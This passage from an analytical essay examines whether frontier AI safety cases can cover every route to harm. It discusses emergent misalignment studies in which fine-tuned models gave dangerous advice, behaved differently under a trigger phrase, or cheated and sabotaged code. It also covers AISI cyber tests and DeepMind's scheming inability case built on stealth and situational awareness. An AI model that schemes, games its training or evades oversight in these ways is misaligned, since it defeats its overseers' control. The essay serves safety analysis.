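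An average error of two points is very good for planning a training run. A safety case depends more on the largest errors than on the average, because a badly forecast task may be the dangerous one. Models trained with similar amounts of compute can also differ widely in capability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) attributes much of this variation to work done after pre-training, so it estimates the upper range of what models reach with a given amount of compute instead of a single expected score. A safety case also needs an upper estimate, because it has to allow for the most capable version of the model that somebody could produce.

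### Capabilities that nobody measured

Each of these forecasts is about a task that somebody has already listed. A forecast can help a developer set the right level for a listed capability, but it doesn't identify capabilities missing from the list. A model's skill at an unlisted harmful task could improve smoothly, but if nobody plotted the curve, the developer might first learn of the capability when a user stumbled on it. Wei and colleagues pointed out that developers do not explicitly train language models on most of the tasks people give them in prompts, and that nobody is likely to know the full range of tasks the models can perform.

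*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an approach that might narrow this gap. It treats scores on many benchmarks as products of underlying capabilities, which it infers from how the scores vary together. If a few such capabilities account for performance on nearly all tasks, a developer could estimate a model's skill at an untested task, but someone would still have to think of the task first.

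Gradual progress can also help because an unlisted capability should appear in a weak and fairly harmless form before it becomes dangerous, which gives developers a chance to notice it and add it to the list. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025), relies on a similar assumption, which it calls "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as compute and research effort increase fairly gradually. Shah and colleagues accept that if AI went in one step from chatbots to a system that could replace all human economic activity, they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem.

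The assumption allows for rapid progress because it relates capabilities to inputs rather than to time. Shah and colleagues expect that AI might speed up AI research, in which case the inputs could grow very quickly. The assumption also concerns capabilities in general, so a particular skill could still appear abruptly. And the early, weak form of a capability gives warning only if somebody recognises it as a sign of something worse. For example, a developer might mistake a model's clumsy attempts at a new kind of fraud for poor accounting.

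### What people can add after training

A developer can finish training a model, test it thoroughly, and still not know what it will be able to do six months later. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques that improve a model after training, such as tool use, better prompting and scaffolding. They compared these techniques by estimating how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most of the gains were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in compute on the relevant benchmark, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, typically cost under 1% as much as the original training.

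The gain from scaffolding alone can be large. Yang and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, gave GPT-4 Turbo a purpose-built interface for searching, editing and testing code. It fixed 12.5% of the real software faults in a standard benchmark, compared with 1.3% when it was given only relevant files and had to answer in one go. Much better models have since replaced GPT-4 Turbo, but a safety case based on the lower figure would have understated what a customer with the right software could do.

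Fine-tuning can bring out a model's hidden abilities. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway et al., 2025) reports that adjusting only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Adjusting thousands or tens of thousands of parameters, still a tiny fraction of the total, closed 95% of it. Because such small adjustments can be enough, a poor score from an untuned model is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

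Evaluators try to allow for this. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Before the main test, it tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, picks a scaffold that suits it, and fixes failures caused by the setup. The published score therefore reflects both the model and that scaffold, and someone else may build a better scaffold.

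Buhl and colleagues' sketch left a margin for such improvements. But Wei and colleagues' examples suggest that the margin is hard to set from experience with earlier models, because some techniques only work above a certain model size. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering helped only once models reached about 100 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but helped models with around 100 billion. A developer who had measured the benefit of either technique on small models would have set the margin at zero. Other researchers soon got smaller models of a different design to follow instructions, so the thresholds can also change.

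### Narrow fine-tuning that changes behavior broadly

Fine-tuning can also change what a model tends to do, sometimes in areas far from the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. They then asked the model eight selected questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including dangerous advice and calls for AI to enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

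In comparison runs, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did fine-tuning on insecure code when the user in each example had requested it for a computer security class, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to matter more than the flaws themselves. In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the request. The resulting model misbehaved when the phrase was present and otherwise seemed normal, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have passed it.

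Later studies suggested that the effect was not specific to code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) reports it in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports, with up to 40% of answers misaligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) traces it largely to a pattern of internal activity associated with toxic characters, and reports that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behavior. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) describes something similar in a model that learned to cheat on its coding exercises, then behaved deceptively and sabotaged code in other settings.

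"Emergent" in these titles means roughly "unexpected". Turner, Soligo and colleagues found the effect in a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so it does not require a large model. The effect is a change in tendencies rather than capabilities, since GPT-4o could already write a speech in favor of enslaving humanity if somebody asked for one in a novel. An inability argument would therefore still hold after this kind of fine-tuning. An argument that the model is safe because it behaves well might not, and a customer could invalidate it by training the model on a narrow set of examples that look unrelated to safety. Someone reviewing a list of hazards for a coding assistant would have been unlikely to include the possibility that training it on sloppy code would lead it to give murderous advice.

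### The current pace

METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best models had a time horizon of about 50 minutes and the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the time horizon by about ten in a year, compared with a little over three when it doubles every seven months.

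The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would make the time horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Whether progress looks steady or sudden therefore depends partly on the scale of the chart, as it did with test scores.

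Even this one well-studied measure has been hard to forecast. In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours on software tasks, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. A few weeks later, a new model reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66. This result led Cotra (2026) to write in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours was close to her original guess, though it came from a different set of tasks, which makes the comparison uncertain.

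Time horizons are also a poor guide to performance on work that is hard to grade. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. The research group Epoch AI also found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train on the result.

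That is only partly reassuring for a safety case, because some of the worst hazards involve tasks with checkable answers. A cyber attacker, for example, knows at once whether a break-in has worked. In November 2025 Britain's AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then beat the revised trend. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees much of this skill as a by-product of general improvement in programming and autonomy. Training a model only to program better could therefore also make it better at cyber attacks.

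In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack had 32 steps, and AISI estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. If every step were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a 30% success rate would imply about 96% reliability per step and an average of 18 completed steps. The real attack was less regular, but an all-or-nothing score clearly missed much of the model's ability.

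AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The builders followed many of the recommended defensive practices and, unlike in earlier tests, did not plant a weakness. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer.

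The conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against cyber misuse, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. Nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.

The jump from no successes to all successes looks like emergence with scale. The scoring was also all-or-nothing here, but that may not explain all of the jump. In the table of imaginary models, a model whose error rate has been halved five times still fails the fifty-step task more than a quarter of the time. The newer OpenAI models must have become far more reliable at each step, better at recovering from mistakes, or able to do something their predecessor could not. AISI saw them form hypotheses, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its test networks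 before. If a model can make its own tools, a list of the tools its developer supplied is a poor guide to its capabilities.

Even so, breaking into networks was already a listed hazard. OpenAI's safety framework defined a "Critical" level of cyber capability, which a model reaches if, for example, it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both newer models meet the Critical threshold. Zero Energy is therefore an example of a listed capability advancing faster than expected, not of an unforeseen hazard. An inability argument for GPT-5.6 Sol could have cited its failures on Zero Energy, but the same argument would have been false for GPT-6 Astra, even though the list of hazards had not changed.

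The network's designers, by contrast, had worked through the ways an attacker might get in and designed the defenses accordingly, which is what AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) means by calling Zero Energy "threat-modelled". The models still found routes that the designers had not deliberately left open. The setup error makes this less striking, but the designers' analysis was also a list of hazards, and specialists had reviewed it.

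## Can sub-claims about an open-ended system cover every case?

Safety case authors can sometimes split a claim completely. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to need at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI offline. Three sub-claims support this, each about one activity in the sequence. A reviewer might object that a delay between two activities could push the total past seven days. The developer can close that gap by adding a sub-claim about the waiting times. The sub-claims then cover the whole period from start to finish.

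A period of time has a beginning and an end. Nobody can draw a similar boundary around the ways a general-purpose AI system might cause severe harm, and this is the basis of an argument against claiming completeness for such a system:

1. The top claim denies that the system will cause severe harm by any route.
2. The author derives the sub-claims from known capabilities and threat models (accounts of who or what might cause harm, and how).
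3. The system can gain capabilities that those sub-claims do not cover.
4. No available procedure shows that no harmful route is missing.
5. So the author has assumed that the sub-claims are sufficient and has not shown it.

The conclusion is about the safety case and does not show whether the system is dangerous. A model could be safe even if the argument for its safety is incomplete.

### Objections to the premises

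A safety case's author could narrow its top claim, but whoever decides on the model's release would still have to worry about the hazards the narrower claim leaves out. Some narrower claims also help less than they appear to. For example, "The model will not cause severe harm by deceiving its developers" still covers an unlimited number of possible deceptions.

Sub-claims don't have to be derived from known dangers, since a general principle might rule out a whole class of harm at once. But in current practice they are. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its critical capability levels, the thresholds at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, by analysing the "main foreseeable paths" to such harm. For cyberattacks, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years and asked experts what each stage had cost the attackers, according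 to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Such a study is a sensible way to learn about known attacks, but it can't reveal a kind of attack that has never happened.

A developer could also stop the system from gaining capabilities by freezing its weights, tools and permissions, which is most practical for a model that stays inside one company. A complete list would then stay complete, but the list might have been incomplete from the start, because a model can have abilities that nobody has found yet. Broad headings help with some surprises, since a new way of breaking into networks still belongs under "cyberattack", but the tests under that heading only cover the methods that somebody thought to test.

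The fourth premise seems to count equally against factory presses and aircraft, which people reasonably use even though no procedure can show that their lists of hazards are complete. A safety case can therefore be worth something without such proof, and a regulator who demanded it would have to ground every airline. But people know less about what might be missing from the list for an advanced AI system. Factories have decades of accident reports from similar presses, while a new AI model may differ from its predecessor in exactly the respects that matter for safety.

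A small trial gives some idea of how incomplete AI hazard lists are. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) drafted a safety case for a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its product code. They then compared the draft with British government guidance on human insiders, meaning staff who abuse their access, and found routes to harm that the draft had missed. The AI might influence employees, make a malicious employee more skilled, or open systems or data to an outsider. The team would have investigated these routes further with more time. They had only sketched the case to try out a method, so a full-time safety team would presumably have missed less. Still, checking one new source revealed several new routes, so the search was not close to finished.

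Someone could accept all four premises and reply that safety arguments only have to make their conclusions probable. The safety case would then need to estimate how likely it is that something is missing, and a list of sub-claims doesn't include that estimate.

### Adding a claim about everything else

An author can make any list complete by adding one more sub-claim, which rules out the residual class. With H₁ to Hₙ for the listed routes and R for the residual class, as before,

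severe harm = H₁ or H₂ or … or Hₙ or R

is true by definition. If the author establishes that none of H₁ to Hₙ will happen and that R won't either, the top claim follows. Nobody can produce a counterexample from outside the list, because R already includes it.

Evidence about R is hard to find. A tester can write an exam in virology but not in "anything else". The new sub-claim covers fewer routes than the original claim, but the routes removed are the ones people understand best and have tests for. The numerical standard is also stricter. If the limit on total risk is one in ten million a year, and the listed hazards account for half of that, everything else combined has to stay below one in twenty million.

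Some evidence does bear on R, even if no one can list what R contains. Restricting what a system can reach, releasing it to a few users first and keeping a working off switch all reduce the damage from many kinds of failure, including unforeseen ones. An explicit claim about R would at least give this evidence a place in the argument.

Google's framework contains no such claim, though Google has committed to looking for further domains of severe risk. Under the framework, a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels poses an acceptable risk, because it should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to "significant or severe risk scenarios". If this phrase means the scenarios Google has modelled, the reasoning is sound but omits R. If it means every possible scenario, the rule depends on R being small. Google's search for further domains supports that only if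 there is reason to think the search would find them.

### Splitting by kind of loss

AI systems keep gaining new capabilities, but the kinds of loss people want to avoid change slowly. Stephen Barrett led an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case, and the reviewers had to define severe harm themselves because DeepMind had not given a threshold. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) defines it as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. The reviewers drew on a scale from Britain's National Protective Security Authority and on New York's RAISE Act, which uses a threshold of more than 50 people killed or severely injured, or $1 billion in property damage.

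An author who adopts the reviewers' definition can replace "the system will not cause severe harm" with three sub-claims, one each for money, deaths and casualties. Together they cover every case of severe harm because the definition includes only those three kinds.

Each of the three is still very broad. To support the claim about deaths, the author has to consider a pathogen, a poisoned water supply, a fault in driverless cars, a failure of hospital computers, and other causes, and the list has no obvious end. The top level of the argument is now complete, but the gap has moved one level down, to the list of ways each loss might occur.

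Starting from losses can still reveal routes to those losses that a list of dangerous capabilities leaves out. For example, someone who asks how a model might cost its users a billion dollars will soon think of a bad software update. They may never think of it by listing the model's dangerous capabilities, because writing software updates is an ordinary skill.

Even the list of losses is open to dispute. Elsewhere in their review, Barrett and colleagues write that AI could extract much more from the personal data Google holds, and they count the resulting erosion of privacy and democratic norms as severe harm. This harm fits none of their three kinds of loss, and it would probably build up over years rather than occur in a single incident. An author can exclude it by definition and keep the split complete, but many readers would then think the top claim covers more than it does.

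### Ruling out a prerequisite

Another way to try to cover unlisted routes to severe harm is to argue that every route requires some particular capability, and then show that the system lacks it. Fuel tank operators reason this way when they fill the space above the fuel with nitrogen. Fuel needs oxygen to burn, so they don't have to list every possible source of a spark.

Filling the tank with nitrogen doesn't prevent fires in materials such as gunpowder, which carry their own source of oxygen. Nitrogen can also suffocate a worker who climbs into the tank, and an argument about fire doesn't cover that harm. A prerequisite argument for AI can fail in the same two ways, because some route to harm may not need the prerequisite, or the harm may be of a kind that the argument doesn't cover.

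The most detailed AI example is Google DeepMind's safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, which Mary Phuong and colleagues published in May 2025. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The case depends on two capabilities. *Situational awareness* is the ability to discover and use relevant facts about one's own deployment, and *stealth* is the ability to get around oversight. Let H mean that the model, if misaligned, causes severe harm. Let S mean that it has stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and A that it has basic situational awareness. The two branches of the argument are then:

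- If H, then both S and A.
- Either not S or not A.
- Therefore not H.

This argument is valid because, if severe harm needs both capabilities, a model that lacks at least one cannot cause it. The next table shows when the conclusion follows, depending on whether severe harm needs both capabilities or only one, and whether the model lacks both or only one.

| What severe harm requires | Model lacks only one capability | Model lacks both |
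|---|---|---|
| Every route needs both | Follows | Follows |
| Every route needs at least one, but some need only one | Not guaranteed | Follows |
| Some route needs neither | Does not follow | Does not follow |

DeepMind's second branch requires only one capability to be missing, so its first branch must establish that every route needs both stealth and situational awareness. A developer who could show that both were missing would have a stronger argument, because it would still hold if someone found a route that needs stealth but not situational awareness. This may be why guidance for the Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation, as Barrett and colleagues report, discourages either-or arguments, since authors often need both halves to be confident enough. Even showing that both capabilities are missing would not rule out a route that needs neither.

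The first branch also depends on a list of threats. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google summarises the 2025 argument as showing that a model needs both capabilities to cause severe harm through "the three threats we expect to be important", which are sabotage of code, of research and of decisions. This supports a claim about all severe harm only if no other threat could cause it. The argument therefore relies on the assumption that the list is complete, which the prerequisite was supposed to make unnecessary.

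### What the reviewers found

Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. As part of the review, they searched for routes to severe harm that did not require the two capabilities.

They started with the reason for thinking that a model would need so much stealth. DeepMind had claimed that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, since oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company. It followed that an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. DeepMind described its support for this as threat modelling and examples, but Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph of assertion and no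 worked examples. They then offered two counter-examples:

- On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. One estimate put the losses in Britain alone at $2 billion or more.
- On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

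A bad change with access to important systems and a failure of the usual checks were enough to cause each disaster, without anyone at either company having to hide anything.

CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. A defender of the safety case might object that both incidents were honest mistakes, whereas the case is about misaligned models. Whether this objection works depends on which top claim DeepMind was making. In the diagram of the argument, the claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the text mostly refers to severe harm through scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind intended the broader claim, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. If they were right, accidents count, and CrowdStrike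 is a counter-example to the premise about human employees.

The accidents are only indirect evidence against the narrower claim. They show that a disastrous change can get past ordinary checks when nobody is trying to conceal it. This suggests that a model with bad aims might need less stealth than the most skilled humans have, though the accidents don't show how much less.

The reviewers also described ways a model inside Google might cause severe harm without either capability. In one, an engineer gives a coding agent access to systems close to live services. The agent changes some settings, and the change passes both the automated checks and a human review. A normal shift in demand later sets off a chain of failures among Google's cloud customers, such as airlines and hospitals. The agent only needs to be able to write and modify code. In another, staff hand over more and more of their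 work to a model that performs well, until nobody understands the systems well enough to notice a fault. Barrett and colleagues considered the coding accident moderately plausible unless Google had further defenses, and the gradual loss of understanding highly plausible without robust oversight. These are informal judgments, made without access to Google's controls. But if either route is possible, DeepMind's conclusion about severe harm could be wrong even if it is right that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked both capabilities.

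Combinations of risks were missing too. Google's framework at the time dealt separately with misuse, AI research and development, and misalignment, so no category covered a person misusing a misaligned model. The company's wider safety plan, by Shah and colleagues, also included harm from honest mistakes and from interactions between many agents. The reviewers could not tell whether the case for Gemini 2.5 Pro was meant to cover misuse combined with scheming, or honest mistakes.

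They were not fully convinced by the second branch either. DeepMind's tests moderately supported the finding that the model did not reliably show the two capabilities on the test tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack them in use. One reason is that a working system also includes documents, memory and tools, which can supply some of the situational awareness the model lacks on its own.

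The reviewers' most fundamental concern was that AI developers are deliberately building the capabilities that the safety case requires their systems to lack. An agent that understands its situation can do more useful work unsupervised. Stealth draws on planning and inventiveness, which also help with ordinary tasks. Deception requires a sense of what other people believe, which a good chatbot also needs. DeepMind expected its argument to hold for immediate successors over about four months, but Barrett and colleagues objected that DeepMind had not tied this period to anything measurable.

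### What can be said for the case

DeepMind's case does not have to prove that a model has good aims, which nobody knows how to do. Testing for two capabilities also takes far less work than investigating every possible threat. The reviewers called the argument unusually explicit compared with other public justifications for releasing AI models, and they commended DeepMind for publishing its tests. An argument in this form is easier to criticise productively than a long report of reassuring test results, because a single route to harm that needs neither capability is enough to refute its general claim.

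The reviewers may also have held the case to a standard it wasn't written to meet. They judged it as support for a decision to deploy a model, but they couldn't establish whether Google had used it that way or published it as research. They also described its shortcomings as typical of the field. It did well as a research paper that set out a new kind of argument and listed some of its own weaknesses.

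The case is most persuasive for the narrower claim about scheming. A model that deliberately tries to cause a disaster, in a company that watches it closely, will usually have to know something about its surroundings and avoid getting caught. If DeepMind had limited the top claim to scheming, the accidents would have fallen outside it, and the main point in dispute would have been how much stealth the model needs.

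### Later models and later versions

In November 2025 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. These scores are consistent with the claim that the model lacked at least one of the capabilities. But Google did not link them to any rule about what risk it would accept, saying that this kind of testing was still new. The September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* had described its capability levels for misalignment as exploratory and illustrative.

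The April 2026 version introduced a "tracked" capability level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level if it is good enough at both that, without further safeguards, Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Stealth here means getting around basic oversight, which is a lower bar than the top human level in the 2025 case, so a model stops counting as incapable sooner. Once a model reaches the level, Google has to assess the remaining risk periodically, and may consider the model's tendencies as well as the defenses around it.

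Google now has a procedure for when the missing capabilities appear, which answers part of the reviewers' concern about developers building them. The procedure doesn't address routes to harm that need neither capability. A model below every level in the framework still counts as acceptable, even if an engineer gives it far too much access.

Besides tests against capability levels, the chapter on loss of control in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) contains a broader assessment of the risk, with a section on key assumptions, and an assessment of alignment that covers cheating and overreach. The reviewers of the 2025 case had to build their own model of the system and guess where it would be used, so a statement of assumptions would have saved them a good deal of work.

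In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues concluded that inability arguments will probably no longer work for the most capable models, citing the stealth and situational awareness that an OpenAI agent showed in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also argued that the DeepMind case had never been a pure inability argument. How much stealth a model needs depends on who is watching it, and DeepMind could assume its own company's oversight. The fictional robotics firm in their study would buy the model without that oversight. If the firm's checks were weaker, a model with much less stealth might get past them, so the firm couldn't reuse DeepMind's conclusion.

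A developer can make its argument less fragile by not relying on any single prerequisite. In a 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic argued that the models were weak at deception on complex tasks and had no consistent dangerous goals, and it also described its monitoring. If a later model became good at deception, the other parts of the argument might still hold. But Anthropic also examined specific pathways to catastrophic harm one at a time, so the report's completeness again depends on a list, in this case of pathways.

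### Capping general capability

A developer could instead keep the whole system below a certain level of general capability and argue that any capability for severe harm, named or unnamed, requires at least that level. This is somewhat plausible. If a few underlying abilities account for most of a model's performance, a model that is weak in all of them is unlikely to excel at an untested task.

Experience could help set the level. Suppose that millions of people have used a model for two years without a catastrophe, and that a new model is no better at anything measurable. The new model is probably not much more dangerous than the old one, even for hazards that nobody has listed, because the earlier users had many chances to run into them. But this record can't show that a model meets a very strict limit on risk. If the old model had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, two years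 would still pass without one about 98% of the time.

Google uses general capability to trigger further testing but does not cap it. For a new version of a model, it looks at features such as size and general benchmark scores to decide whether the model has changed enough to need a fresh assessment. An unexpected jump in capability can therefore prompt new tests even if nobody knows what caused it, but the tests still concern the listed dangers.

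A cap on general capability can miss dangerous specialized skills. A model trained mainly on biology might score poorly on general tests and still be able to help design a pathogen. The cap also has to hold after customers fine-tune the model and add tools, so developers have to set it well below the level that seems dangerous. This is commercially unattractive for frontier companies, which are trying to sell greater general capability. The approach suits smaller or older models better.

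A cap on capability also doesn't prevent harm that requires almost no capability. CrowdStrike's faulty update was configuration data with no intelligence, and it did its damage because 8.5 million machines accepted it. A very limited model with permission to send updates to the same machines could do as much damage, so a developer who relies on low capability also has to restrict what the system can reach.

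## The objection that safety belongs to the whole system

The CrowdStrike outage began with a faulty file. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who treats safety as a property of the whole system, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents can also happen when every part works as specified.

One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost during its descent. The landing legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded, which was normal and expected. The software, following its specification, treated these signals as a landing and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both met their requirements, so making either one more reliable would not have saved the lander. Its designers had not considered how the two would interact. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, as opposed to a component failure accident, in which something breaks.

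Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specification over a given time and under given conditions. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench, but its safety depends on the plant around it, so she regards claims about the safety of a valve on its own as meaningless.

Her account also covers organisations. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized near Zeebrugge, Belgium, after sailing with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. The crew had taken on ballast to lower the bow because the harbour's loading ramp did not suit the ship. The first officer had left the doors early to keep to schedule, and the captain couldn't see them and had no indicator light. The water was shallow, and the flood could run to one side across the open car deck. A sister ship had once crossed safely with its doors open. Leveson writes that the people in charge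 of the harbour, the ship's design and the timetable each decided sensibly on the information they had. The ferry is a less pure example than the lander, though, because the man whose job was to close the doors was asleep.

Leveson concludes that safety is a control problem, in which someone or something has to enforce limits on how the parts behave together. A controller needs a goal, a way to act on the system, a way to observe it, and a model of its current state. The lander's software had a model that wrongly placed the craft on the ground.

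### Testing the objection

Applied to safety cases, Leveson's position suggests the following argument:

1. Safety is a system-level property.
2. Claims about parts in isolation do not establish a system-level property.
3. Decomposition argues from claims about parts to a claim about the whole.
4. Therefore decomposition cannot establish that a system is safe.

Few people who write safety cases would dispute the first premise. Kelly requires every safety case to state its context, for much the same reason that Leveson refuses to call a valve safe without knowing the system it is used in.

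The second premise is true, but only because of the words "in isolation". Leveson herself says that the cells of an apple can eventually explain its shape, although shape means nothing at the level of a cell. Claims about parts can likewise support a claim about the whole if the author adds claims about how the parts interact. Kelly and McDermid's pattern for splitting a system by function requires these added claims. Rushby's *Formalism in Safety Cases* (2010) describes using established claims about a subsystem as evidence in the case for a larger system. For the lander, the larger case would have needed the claim that no signal from the legs could stop the engines before it landed. A reviewer could have asked for evidence of that claim, which was false.

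The third premise holds for the GSN standard's split into sub-systems A, B and C, but it fails for hazard-directed decomposition. In the insulin pump example, one sub-claim concerns the patient's blood sugar falling too low. The pump's motor, its software, the dose a nurse enters and the patient's last meal could all contribute, so the sub-claim is about the whole system. Hawkins allows the claims in his main argument to concern either the system or its parts. A hazard-directed case for the lander would have included the claim that the engines do not stop before touchdown. To support that claim, the team would have needed to ask what could stop the engines, and the landing signal is an obvious answer.

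### What is left of the objection

Further down the diagram, hazard claims usually turn into claims about parts. Suppose the pump's safety case supports the claim about low blood sugar with evidence that the motor, sensor and alarm are each reliable. This is an argument from parts to whole, so Leveson's objection applies at that level.

Measures against different hazards can also conflict. Leveson gives the example of automatic train doors, which must stay shut unless the train has stopped at a platform, but must open anywhere in an emergency. A lock that satisfies the first requirement might trap passengers in a burning carriage. Similarly, a more sensitive hospital alarm will miss fewer emergencies, but staff who hear too many false alarms may start to ignore it.

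If all the hazard claims are true of the finished system, conflicts like these cannot make the top claim false. If the lock traps passengers, the claim about emergency exits is false. But the evidence can be misleading, because one team may have tested the emergency exit before another team fitted the lock, and both test reports will still be in the safety case. Each sub-claim therefore needs evidence from the system with every other safety measure in place.

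Checking interactions between hazards directly soon becomes impractical. Twenty hazards form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, not counting the measures against them. Checking only pairs could also miss an accident like the ferry's, which required several conditions at once.

### When splitting a system into parts works

Leveson accepts that engineers can often study parts separately. In her account, this works when the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as together, and interact in ways simple enough to examine in pairs. It works badly when there are feedback loops.

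The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon described a less demanding condition in his 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity*. He called a system nearly decomposable if interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. Each part then behaves almost independently over short periods, and over long periods the other parts affect it only through their aggregate behavior.

Simon gives the example of a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. Suppose a temperature difference between cubicles in one room shrinks as e^(−t), with t in hours, and a difference between rooms shrinks as e^(−t/50). After five hours, less than 1% of the difference between cubicles remains, but about 90% of the difference between rooms does, so an engineer studying one room for an afternoon can ignore the rest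 of the building. Over a week, heat from the other rooms matters, but the engineer needs only their average temperatures.

A trained language model does not appear to meet this condition if its "parts" are the subjects it deals with. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code changed its answers to questions about ruling the world, so the link between programming and ethics was not weak. OpenAI traced much of this effect to one pattern of internal activity, which suggests that the model has some internal structure, but that structure spanned subjects. A developer who splits a claim about a model's behavior by subject can't assume that training in one subject leaves the other sub-claims true.

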